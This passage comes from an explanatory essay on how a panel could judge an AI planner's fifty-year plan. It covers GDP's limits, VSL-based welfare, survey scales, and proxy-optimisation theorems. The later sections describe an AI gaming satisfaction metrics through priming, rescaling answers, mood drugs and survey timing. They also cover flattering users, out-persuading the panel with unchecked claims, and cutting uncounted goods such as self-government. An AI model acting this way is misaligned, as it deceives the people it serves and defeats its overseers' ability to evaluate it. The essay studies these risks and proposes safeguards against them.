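To show why, Trammell imagines a list of possible goods. The first grows 5 per cent a year, the second 5/2 per cent, the third 5/3 per cent, and so on. A world that invents only the first good grows at 5 per cent in the long run, while one that invents the first five grows at 1 per cent and is better to live in. Within either world, richer countries can afford more of every good, boom years are better than recessions, and later decades are better than earlier ones. An economist in either world would therefore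 find GDP a reliable guide to welfare, but ranking the two worlds by GDP would put the worse one first.

The panel is in a similar position. Its members may trust GDP because life is better in Norway than in Niger, or better now than in 1920, but they have never seen two futures of their own country and checked which had the higher GDP. A rival plan that forecasts growth of 2.5 per cent instead of 4.4 might be worse, or it might introduce many more new things whose numbers grow slowly.

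Trammell gives two reasons to expect new goods to slow growth in practice. Researchers who work on more goods have less time for each. And if producers learn by doing, they may improve slowly at first because they are making so little.

In another of his examples, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. By the time a good is free, people spend nothing on it and have moved on to newer goods that are still scarce. Measured growth never speeds up, even though the output of one good after another grows enormously.

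This gives a planner that searches for high GDP growth a reason to prefer more of the same. It could raise the forecast by leaving out the string quartets, and the panel could not tell from the growth figure that the quartets were missing.

It is harder to say how often the problem arises. Trammell thinks GDP and prosperity are only weakly related across possible futures twenty or more years ahead, but he gives examples instead of an estimate because people are unlikely to agree on how probable each future is. The quartet example also depends on people reaching a point where they have enough food. If demand for some fast-growing good never faded, that good could keep a large share of spending and keep GDP growth high.

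Horii (2025) gives some reason to think that GDP can still track welfare when new goods appear. In his model, long-run real GDP growth stays closely related to growth in money-metric utility, which measures wellbeing by the money people would need to reach it at fixed prices. But the model doesn't show that GDP will track welfare under the panel's plan.

Valuing everything at today's prices would remove the path dependence, but it can give absurd results. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at today's prices would be enormous, even though people would have gained little besides orange juice. Trammell doubts that any single number would be an adequate measure.

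### Inferring living standards from the value of life

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose an alternative that uses the value of a statistical life in a new way, to measure how much better life has become. They begin with Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Comparing incomes misses this gain, because Rothschild could not have bought antibiotics at any price.

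Their method starts from the fact that someone who dies loses all the wellbeing they expected from the rest of their life. Call this lifetime utility W, and let m be the wellbeing they would get from one more dollar. The VSL is W / m, so W = VSL × m. Nobody can observe m directly, but saving shows how it changes. People who save at an interest rate i give up a dollar now for slightly more than a dollar next year. If they are content with the amount they save, m must be changing by ρ − i a year, where ρ is the rate at which they discount later wellbeing. Therefore

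growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula doesn't need a price index or a list of goods. Freedom, clean air and better medicine count as long as they make people value their remaining years more.

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate how much lifetime utility grew in the United States between 1940 and 2024. The value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0 per cent a year in current dollars. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and an average interest rate of 4.7 per cent, lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 per cent a year, or nearly sevenfold over the whole period. With another estimate of the VSL, it grew about fivefold. Standard methods, which calculate wellbeing from consumption using a fixed formula, give about a doubling.

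This result challenges the low ceiling on wellbeing in Jones's earlier model. Trammell and Jones suggest that new goods raise that ceiling. If so, AI might bring larger gains than the model allowed, and a society that used AI would accept a larger risk of extinction.

The estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate, however. The baseline rate is 1 percentage point above the return on US Treasury bills. If the right rate is 4 points above that return, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. An extra 3 points a year, compounded over 84 years, divides the result by about twelve.

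The timing of the gains is also odd. In the baseline, they all come before 1980, and lifetime utility then falls by 0.5 per cent a year. This may only reflect a change of data, because the figures for 1940 to 1980 come from one consistent study of wages in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure comes from the Department of Transportation. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubted that much could be learned by joining the two.

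People may also have become more afraid of dying for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. According to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Trammell and Jones mention a loss of belief in heaven and call their calculation "just suggestive". Trammell's earlier post adds that workers may have changed their minds about how dangerous some jobs are. The method therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that GDP can miss large gains than to any particular figure. It also needs choices that people have already made, so for year fifty the panel would have to forecast the VSL instead of GDP.

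### Fast growth that GDP hardly shows

AI already shows how far output and GDP can diverge. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how much AI the United States produced from 2023 to 2025. Spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion to $219 billion, or about 144 per cent a year. Computing capacity grew faster, at about 213 per cent a year, because chips improved.

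Models improved as well. The price of getting answers of a given quality fell by about 94 per cent a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as it had the year before. Since spending on answers also more than doubled, their quality-adjusted quantity rose about 39-fold each year. Training grew more slowly, but output as a whole still grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year.

Korinek and McKelvey then calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that every data centre and AI laboratory is on an island. In 2025 the island sold $164 billion of AI services to the rest of the country, invested $110 billion in training new models, and imported $23 billion of electricity and labour, so its GDP was about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. After adjusting for quality, and in 2023 dollars, the figure is $31 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, although nobody would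 have bought anything like that much AI at 2023 prices.

National GDP barely moved, partly because AI prices fell almost as fast as output rose, so spending on AI grew much less than the quantity produced. Official statistics also adjust for quality cautiously. Most AI services are also intermediate goods, like the flour a baker buys. When a law firm uses AI to draft a contract, GDP counts the firm's bill to its client and does not count the AI separately.

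If all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final products, it would have added about 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat these figures as an upper bound. They measure quality mainly by performance on standard tests and acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Conversable Economist similarly objects that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain point. So people may have gained only modestly so far, as GDP indicates, even though the machines' capacity has grown enormously.

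Earlier worries about missing growth from computers and the internet turned out to be exaggerated. Korinek and McKelvey accept this but think AI could be different. Better computers helped people work, so the gains were limited by what people could do with them. AI may replace the people, which would remove that limit.

Neither measure would show how life had changed. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved into factories. Showing that would have required counting factories and textile workers in towns. Coyle and Poquiz recommend surveys of how people spend their time, from which the panel could learn more about an ordinary day in year fifty than it could from GDP.

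### When machines produce for machines

Whether GDP includes what one machine makes for another depends largely on how long the product lasts. If the buyer uses it up in making something else, its value is counted only as part of the price of the final product. If it lasts for years, as a robot or a data centre does, it counts as investment and adds to GDP when someone buys it. International accounting rules have treated research as investment since 2008, and Korinek and McKelvey treat the training of AI models in the same way. An economy in which machines mostly build more machines could therefore have an enormous GDP.

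Suppose an economy has 100 robots, and each can make one new robot a year or consumer goods of the same value. If people take a fifth of the output as consumer goods, the robots build 80 more robots and GDP grows by 80 per cent a year. If people take only a twentieth, GDP grows by 95 per cent a year. The second economy grows faster from the start, but people in it consume less for the first 17 years. If people take nothing, GDP doubles every year without benefiting anyone.

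Trammell defines real GDP as what consumption would be if people saved nothing. By this definition, an investment such as a new robot counts because its makers could have produced something for people to consume instead. Counting investment this way is reasonable when people decide how much to invest and expect to benefit later. It is less reasonable if the machines are too specialised to make anything people want, or if people no longer control what the machines make.

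An economy transformed by AI could grow very fast. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and thinks robots could eventually do better. But growth might stall if something people want stays scarce, such as natural beaches, some aspects of governance or the company of other people. A ban on renting out beaches would then make GDP growth explode again, though people would be worse off. Trammell sees about an even chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, though he expects machines to take over all production eventually. A low growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that a plan would change little.

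The panel can at least ask how much of the $350,000 per head would reach people. If households consume two-thirds of GDP now and only a fifth in year fifty, annual consumption per person would rise from about $27,000 to $70,000. That is less than a threefold rise, while GDP per person would rise nearly ninefold. The panel should also ask what the $70,000 would buy, since the total could be the same whether people had a few familiar things in abundance or many new ones.

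## Surveys of life satisfaction and of what people would choose

The panel could find out what people get for their money by asking them how their lives are going. The forecasts on its summary page already include a rise in average life satisfaction from 6.4 to 8.1. A satisfaction score doesn't depend on prices, and people can take anything into account in their answers, including courts and councils, which no other figure on the page covers. But nobody can check a score of 8 against an instrument, so researchers have to test indirectly whether it means anything.

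### What the scores predict

One way to test satisfaction surveys is to check whether people act on what they report. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used roughly 700,000 observations from surveys that follow the same people for years in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who reported lower satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital the following year.

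The single score has no unit, but in nine of twelve comparisons it predicted these events better than a set of facts economists usually rely on, covering people's income, work, education and family. The margins were mostly small. For house moves in Germany, the model with the score explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the model with the facts explained 8.9 per cent.

Those scores were for parts of life, but satisfaction with life as a whole also responds to events. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. According to a summary in *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being*, wellbeing fell and stayed lower after the death of a spouse, divorce or unemployment. To rule out the possibility that unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, researchers have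 followed the same workers over time and studied people whose companies closed. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* reviews this work, which indicates that unemployment itself lowers satisfaction.

### How a ranking of averages can reverse

Someone who answers 8 on a life satisfaction survey is presumably more satisfied than when they answered 7. Averaging the answers treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but it may not be. Bond and Lang showed how much results can depend on this assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

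Suppose that wellbeing in each of two countries follows a bell curve. Country A has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Country B has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so its people are less happy on average but differ more. Now replace each person's level of wellbeing H with e^H. Everyone keeps the same place in the order, but differences near the top become larger. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

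e^(μ + σ²/2)

Country A's average is therefore e^(0.2 + 0.5) = 2.01, and country B's is e^(0 + 0.72) = 2.05, which puts B ahead. If the more unequal country had started ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale far enough would have reversed the ranking. Survey answers show only the order, so we can't tell from them which version is right. Bond and Lang conclude that the usual statistical models can rank two groups securely only if their spreads are exactly equal. They think the conditions for ranking groups without such a model are unlikely ever to hold. They checked the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research against these conditions, and the results failed.

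Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that he would rather have governments look at suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. Bond added that people like a single summary score because it is "a really seductive thing".

The panel's forecast could hide this kind of problem. Suppose 70 per cent of people now answer 7 and 30 per cent answer 5, which gives the average of 6.4. In year fifty, 90 per cent answer 9 and 10 per cent answer 0, which gives 8.1. If an answer of 0 means a life so miserable that it should count as −20, the average for year fifty is 6.1, which is lower than today's.

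The panel can guard against this by asking what share of people would give each answer. If a smaller share would answer 0 in year fifty than now, a smaller share would answer 1 or below, and so on up the scale, then year fifty ranks higher no matter how large each step on the scale is. This still assumes that people in both periods mean the same thing by each number.

### How people use the scale

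Bond and Lang showed what could happen if the steps between points on a satisfaction scale were very uneven. Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest that the steps are not very uneven, because people's chance of leaving a home or job fell almost in a straight line as their satisfaction rose. This evidence is indirect, since the chance of leaving might not change evenly with how people feel.

Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure the steps between answers directly in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026). They asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their lives, then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had considered the answers to be. Scores could range from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about 36 per cent of those who passed the checks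 said they had meant the steps to be equal. Sliders left in their random starting positions would score about 0.3, so the average person's scale is uneven enough to matter.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. For about 60 per cent of them, some way of spacing the answers would reverse the direction of the result. The share fell to 25 per cent when they allowed only spacings about as uneven as the average person's. Almost none of the statistically significant main findings reversed within that limit. Bond and Lang are therefore right that reversals are possible, but the finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied is fairly safe.

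People may also use the scale differently. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) works out what researchers can still infer when two equally happy people give different answers. Some people use only a few "focal" values. The same person's standards can also change, so that a 7 this year doesn't mean what it meant ten years ago. Researchers can check for this by asking people how satisfied they remember being and comparing that with what they said at the time, though people can misremember. Researchers can't do this across fifty years of radical change, because most people who answer the last survey won't have taken the first.

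### The price of a point

The size of an effect is much less certain than its direction, and governments need to know the size to compare policies. In 2021 the UK Treasury issued guidance that lets officials include life satisfaction in cost-benefit analysis. The unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. The recommended value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A scheme that raises 500 people's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years produces 500 × 0.2 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million.

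The lower end of the range is the Treasury's value for a QALY, about £70,000, divided by seven, which assumes that a year in full health is worth seven more points of life satisfaction than being dead. The upper end comes from estimates of how much extra income raises life satisfaction by one point.

Life-satisfaction surveys can be used to estimate how much extra income would make up for a hardship, but these estimates are sensitive to assumptions about how people use the rating scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur used survey data on 1.2 million Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10. Being unemployed was associated with a score 0.662 points lower, and each unit of the logarithm of income with a score 0.402 points higher. To make up for unemployment, the logarithm of income would have to rise by 0.662 / 0.402 = 1.647, so income would have to be about 5.2 times as high. For someone on $54,000,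 that is an extra $226,000 a year. This calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. When Kaiser and Lepinteur let the steps be as uneven as people's answers suggest, the estimate ranged from $186,000 to $312,000.

The same data would make a point of satisfaction worth about $134,000 a year (54,000 / 0.402) for a small change. The Treasury's value is far lower because the Treasury assumes that extra money raises satisfaction much more. An official could multiply the estimated benefits of a wellbeing programme several times by choosing a different study.

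At the Treasury's price, the panel's plan would be worth about £440 billion a year, because raising 20 million people's satisfaction by 1.7 points produces 34 million WELLBYs a year. The total would be the same whether the points came from closer friendships, the plan's mood-altering medicine or a change in what people mean when they rate their satisfaction as 8.

The panel can at least ask what would produce the forecast rise in life satisfaction. If the American pattern held over time, multiplying income by 8.75 would add 0.402 × ln 8.75, or about 0.9 points. This estimate is probably too high, because the economist Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that countries did not become happier as they grew richer to the extent that comparisons of rich and poor people would suggest. So roughly half of the forecast rise, and perhaps much more, has to come from something other than money.

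### Getting used to things

Satisfaction often changes less in the long run than people expect, because they adapt. Researchers once thought that nearly everyone returned to a fixed level of satisfaction after good and bad events. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes how long-running surveys have since shown that this is only partly true.

*The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2019) used yearly surveys from 2002 to 2016 to follow Australians through 18 kinds of event. The surveys measured life satisfaction with one question and mood and energy with nine others. Separation, serious illness or injury, and major financial loss lowered both measures, and people showed no sign of getting used to them in the following years. Any lift in mood from a good event was gone within two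 years, though a windfall or retirement left people more satisfied with their lives for longer. Marriage and the birth of a child raised life satisfaction but had no overall effect on mood, so a planner could make a policy look better or worse by choosing which of the two to measure.

Other studies of losses have similar findings. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found little evidence that German men got used to being unemployed. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that recovery from the death of a spouse takes about seven years on average and may never be complete.

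If losses last and many gains fade, survey results depend heavily on when people are asked. The panel plans to review results every five years. A planner could get a better review by introducing its most welcome changes in year four, so that the gains in satisfaction had little time to fade. The panel should ask how satisfied people are both immediately after each change and several years later.

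### Learning to want little

When someone's satisfaction score recovers after a loss, they may feel better, they may be using the scale differently, or they may have stopped hoping for what they lost. Amartya Sen thought this last possibility was a serious objection to judging lives by satisfaction at all. He argued that people who have been poor or powerless for a long time often adjust their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies. A landless labourer or a wife with no say in her own household may report being content, but that doesn't make their deprivation acceptable.

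Some of Sen's evidence came from people's reports of their own health. Kerala has long had much higher life expectancy than Bihar, another Indian state, but its people reported more illness. Sen thought this was because people with better schooling and medical care are more likely to recognise that they are ill. A government that relied on self-reports might therefore have sent doctors to Kerala when Bihar needed them more.

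Unlike Bond and Lang's objection, Sen's would apply even to a perfect measure of satisfaction, with equal steps that everyone used in the same way. Such a measure would still show the labourer as content, so Sen preferred to ask what people are able to do and be.

Taken too far, his argument would let officials dismiss any answer they disliked. It would be insulting, for instance, to assume that disabled people who are satisfied with their lives have merely lowered their hopes. They may know something that outsiders don't. Adaptation also has limits, since people keep reporting lower satisfaction after years of unemployment or illness. It is hard to tell whether people are content because they have found other good things or because they have given up.

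One reasonable test is whether people would still be content if they knew about the alternatives and could have them. A researcher can apply it to a labourer by offering land or wages. It is much harder to apply to people fifty years into an AI's plan who have never had a vote and don't miss it. They could rate their life satisfaction at 8 out of 10 whether they had found a better way to live together or had learned to want little.

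### When people would choose something else

Another way to test satisfaction as a measure is to see whether people would choose the life they think would satisfy them most. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave survey respondents pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. One pair was an $80,000 job with reasonable hours and about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a $140,000 job with unusual hours. A respondent might say the first job would make them happier but that they would take the second.

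The two answers usually agreed, which supports using satisfaction as an indicator, but the exceptions were systematic. Among options that people expected to make them equally happy, they tended to favour those that promised more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

This could mean that people value these things for their own sake, or that they choose badly. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* describes how the group came to doubt that such choices are mistakes, since even well-informed people don't always put happiness first. The case for trusting these choices is strong for family happiness, because few parents who gave up some of their own satisfaction for their children would call it a mistake. It is weaker for status, because people might regret chasing it and a plan cannot raise everyone's rank.

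If people want more than satisfaction, an index could include the other things they want, weighted by how much they want them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, drew up a list of 136 aspects of life from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists. They then had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that offered different amounts of several aspects.

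Choices like these show how much people value one aspect relative to another. If people are evenly split between an option with one more point of life satisfaction and an option with two more points of freedom, a point of freedom has half the weight of a point of satisfaction. With enough choices, researchers can estimate a weight for every aspect on the list, then multiply each weight by how much of that aspect a policy would add.

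The overall wellbeing of the respondent and their family had the highest weight in the results. Happiness, life satisfaction and aspects of family, health, security, values and freedoms also had high weights. The panel's three indicators, income, lifespan and satisfaction, cover part of this list, but none directly measures freedom, security or whether people can live by their values. In a summary reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Happiness and Satisfaction Are Not Everything* (2015), the same group doubted that the UK government's four questions about satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether life feels worthwhile are enough.

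In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked survey respondents which people's lives and what period they had been thinking about when they answered. Respondents gave most, but not all, of the weight to themselves and to the present. An average satisfaction score may therefore be a poor measure of whether parents expect their children to do well, which is a serious gap in judging a fifty-year plan.

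The group has also tried to correct for differences in how people use scales by asking calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Someone who rates everything high on these questions probably rates their life high for the same reason. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that the results suggest people use scales in a similar way from one topic to another, which the correction depends on.

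Weights based on people's choices would give the panel a better summary page, but they have some of the same limits as the value of a statistical life. They describe what Americans today would give up for a little more of something they already know. The choices were also hypothetical. A respondent who has always had freedom may give it a modest weight because they imagine having slightly less of it rather than losing nearly all of it.

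### Two kinds of approval

The satisfaction figure of 8.1 is a forecast of what other people will say about their lives in fifty years, while the panel's approval is what its members think of the plan today. The two can easily differ. Members might reject a future because it seems strange, even if its inhabitants would be delighted with it, or approve one because it reads well, even if its inhabitants would hate it.

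An AI system that gains from high scores has a reason to influence them, whether they measure a panel's approval or a population's reported satisfaction. It can try to sway a handful of panel members during a review of a few months, but it has decades to influence how satisfied an entire population says it is. During that time it may also run the schools, clinics and news services that shape how people see their lives.

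### Flattery and the people who like it

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot keeps agreeing with people. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had twelve conversations with a chatbot about personal problems or did not use one. Some chatbots affirmed whatever the person thought, some challenged it, and some stayed neutral. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

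People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. If the developers had judged the chatbots by these ratings, they would have chosen the agreeable one. But its users did not end up in a better general mood, and they were no more likely to feel understood by other people. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as before, so apparently their view of that time had changed.

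In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose a chatbot therefore doesn't protect them from flattery, because many prefer the one that flatters them.

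The fall in social satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replicating. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that the main comparisons were with the neutral chatbot rather than with no chatbot. They also worry that self-reports would miss some harm, because someone who sees less of other people may gradually lose the ability to get on with them but not feel lonely for years.

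The trial is partly reassuring for the panel. Three weeks of flattery raised people's opinion of the chatbot but not their general wellbeing, which suggests that answers to broad questions about life are harder to influence than ratings of a service. But the chatbot was only being agreeable, and a system that searched for ways to raise people's answers to the life satisfaction question might find a more effective method than flattery.

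### Persuading the panel

Persuasion is the more immediate danger to the panel's own approval. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in written conversations of about 14 minutes. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

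The effect extended to charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The people it talked to could hardly tell which claims were false. A panel that has a nine-thousand-page plan and an AI adviser to explain it gets far more claims than anyone can check.

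Hackenburg and colleagues also found that debaters did not become significantly more persuasive after two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, so having trained people argue the other side may not offset an AI's advantage. Limiting the AI was more effective. When it had to write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The panel could impose the same limit on any system that argues for a plan, though the system would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

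The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. This fading would not help much if a panel voted only once, straight after the presentation, which is a good reason to make the panel wait. Members could stop talking to the system that wrote the plan, spend six months or more with independent advisers, and only then decide. A waiting period would do less for the people living under the plan, who might talk to such systems every day.

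### Raising the answers without improving the lives

Neither trial tested whether an AI system can raise reported life satisfaction, but earlier evidence suggests several ways to try. The system could get people to think about something pleasant just before the survey, since the students who had just answered a question about dating judged their whole lives by their dating. It could teach people that a 10 means having no serious complaints, which would raise the average without changing how anyone feels. It could keep them from learning about better lives, as in Sen's argument, or give them a medicine that lifts their mood for the week of the survey. It could also make the survey so hard to complete that people who are ill or unhappy don't finish it.

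A planner could also come upon such methods without any intention to deceive, just by keeping whichever versions of its towns scored highest.

The panel can make these methods harder to use. An organisation with no connection to the planner could run the survey on unannounced dates and follow up with people who don't reply. It could include calibration questions to detect changes in how people use the scale. It could also randomly choose some districts where AI systems may not discuss the plan with residents for several months, and compare those residents' answers with everyone else's. None of these checks would detect a medicine that made everyone content all the time, because people's answers would be true. Robert Nozick used his experience machine to ask whether such contentment is enough, which is a question about what people should want.

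The panel could also check the survey answers against behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald found that dissatisfied people tend to leave, so if residents of the new towns answered 8 but kept moving out, the panel would have good reason to doubt their answers. This check works only if people have somewhere else to go and can afford to move. The panel could therefore require the plan to keep some towns that are run the older way and open to anyone, and then count how many people move in each direction.

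## Mathematical results on maximising an incomplete measure

If people can leave the towns, the panel would learn from departures that life under the plan had gone wrong, but only once people were living there. When it first votes, the panel has three indicators, all of which leave things out. Several researchers have used simple models to work out what happens to the things a measure omits when a planner maximises it. In a model they can write down everything people care about, which nobody can do for year fifty. The theorems are certain, but it is debatable whether their assumptions fit the panel's plan.

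### What happens to uncounted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of features, all of which people want more of. Each feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. People can't write down everything that matters to them, so they give an AI system a proxy that counts only some of the features. The system then raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

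One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose true value is the sum of the four scores, no score can fall below 0, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. True value is highest when every score is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with 7.1 on each of those and 0 on variety and wellbeing, for a total of 14.1.

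Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that this always happens in their model. When the system settles at a maximum of the proxy, every uncounted feature is at its floor. If an uncounted feature were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to raise a counted feature would then increase the proxy, so the system could not have been at a maximum.

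The argument holds for any weights and any number of counted features, as long as the proxy leaves out at least one feature. Self-government takes up people's time and slows down building projects. If the panel's indicators ignore it, a planner that maximises them has a reason to keep cutting it.

The proof assumes that cutting an uncounted feature always frees resources, but often it doesn't. A planner that wants high incomes today needs educated workers and honest courts, so it would keep both even if nobody counted them. The satisfaction indicator may similarly protect self-government, as long as people who lose their vote report lower satisfaction. But this protection lasts only until the planner can get the same figures with fewer resources. If machines do the work and medicine keeps people content, the planner no longer needs educated workers or self-government. The assumption is then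 more realistic, so the theorem may describe a world transformed in this way better than it describes ours.

### How bad the result can get

A world with its uncounted features at their minimum levels isn't necessarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that, under a condition called compactness, maximising an incomplete proxy pushes true value below any given level, provided an uncounted feature has a low enough minimum. Compactness means that, for any level of true value, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This is plausible if people gain less and less from each feature as they get more of it. Without compactness, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

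The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests the condition on a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best point has equal amounts of both. Then 2^x = 10, which gives about 3.32 of each and a true value of 6.64. A planner that maximises happiness cuts beauty to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19. Happiness is then about 4.25, and so is true value.

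Suppose the world starts with 3 of each. The planner uses up the spare resources first, and then starts cutting beauty:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and true value rise together. Between the third row and the last, happiness rises by 6 per cent and true value falls by 29 per cent. If beauty could fall to −10, the planner would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would be about −5.7.

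Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm at the floors the world actually has. The example satisfies compactness, but if the world starts with 2 of each, maximising happiness raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's planner would make the same mistake if true value ranked worlds in the same order but could never fall below some minimum.

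### When maximising is worse than doing nothing

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires every best possible world to have some uncounted feature above its floor. A planner that maximises the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its floor, so it cannot reach a best world. In the example, the loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. A panel might accept such a loss if it had no way of finding a best world anyway.

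Actual Balance requires that some uncounted feature is above its floor now, and that every possible world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the planner had done nothing. A world that starts with 3 of each meets the condition, since its value is 6 and no world without beauty exceeds 4.25, but a world that starts with 2 of each does not.

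A society in a poor state can therefore gain from a crude measure. Where war has left people with little food, safety or freedom, a planner that maximised only life expectancy might well make life better, because it would have little left to destroy. The panel's country is already fairly rich and healthy, so it probably has more to lose. Even from the poor start, the planner in Neth's example continues past the point where true value is highest. If it left beauty at 2 until resources ran out, true value would rise to 6, then lose most of that gain by the time the planner finished.

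The panel can try to judge whether Actual Balance holds without picturing year fifty in detail. It has to name something the indicators leave out and ask whether any future with none of it could be better than the present. This only requires ranking those futures against the present, not scoring them. Many people would answer confidently about protection from torture, but less confidently about elections, particularly for people whose wants may have changed. Such a feature may exist even if the panel can't think of one.

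These results describe the outcome the planner eventually reaches, but Neth stresses that they don't show how long that takes. A fifty-year plan might end well before or well after the harm begins.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing features to the proxy does not remove the danger, because the proxy can still weigh them wrongly. Suppose an index in Neth's example counts both features but gives happiness nine times the weight of beauty. A planner that starts with 3 of each and maximises 9x + y ends with 4.17 of happiness and 1 of beauty. The true value, x + y, falls from 6 to 5.17.

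Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider worlds where no feature can rise without another falling. If any of these worlds has a low true value, some index that counts every feature will lead a planner to it. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant, with an objective that includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it serves as many cheap meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

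Even a proxy that agrees with people about nearly every outcome can fail. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, an AI system controls two trains at a junction. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, only one train turning at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is, and both turning, which causes a crash, at 0. The proxy matches these values except that it gives the crash a 1, so a system that maximises it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, disastrous proxies exist no matter how rarely a proxy is allowed to disagree with people. They do not address how likely anyone is to end up with such a proxy, and they acknowledge that the one they construct is not very natural.

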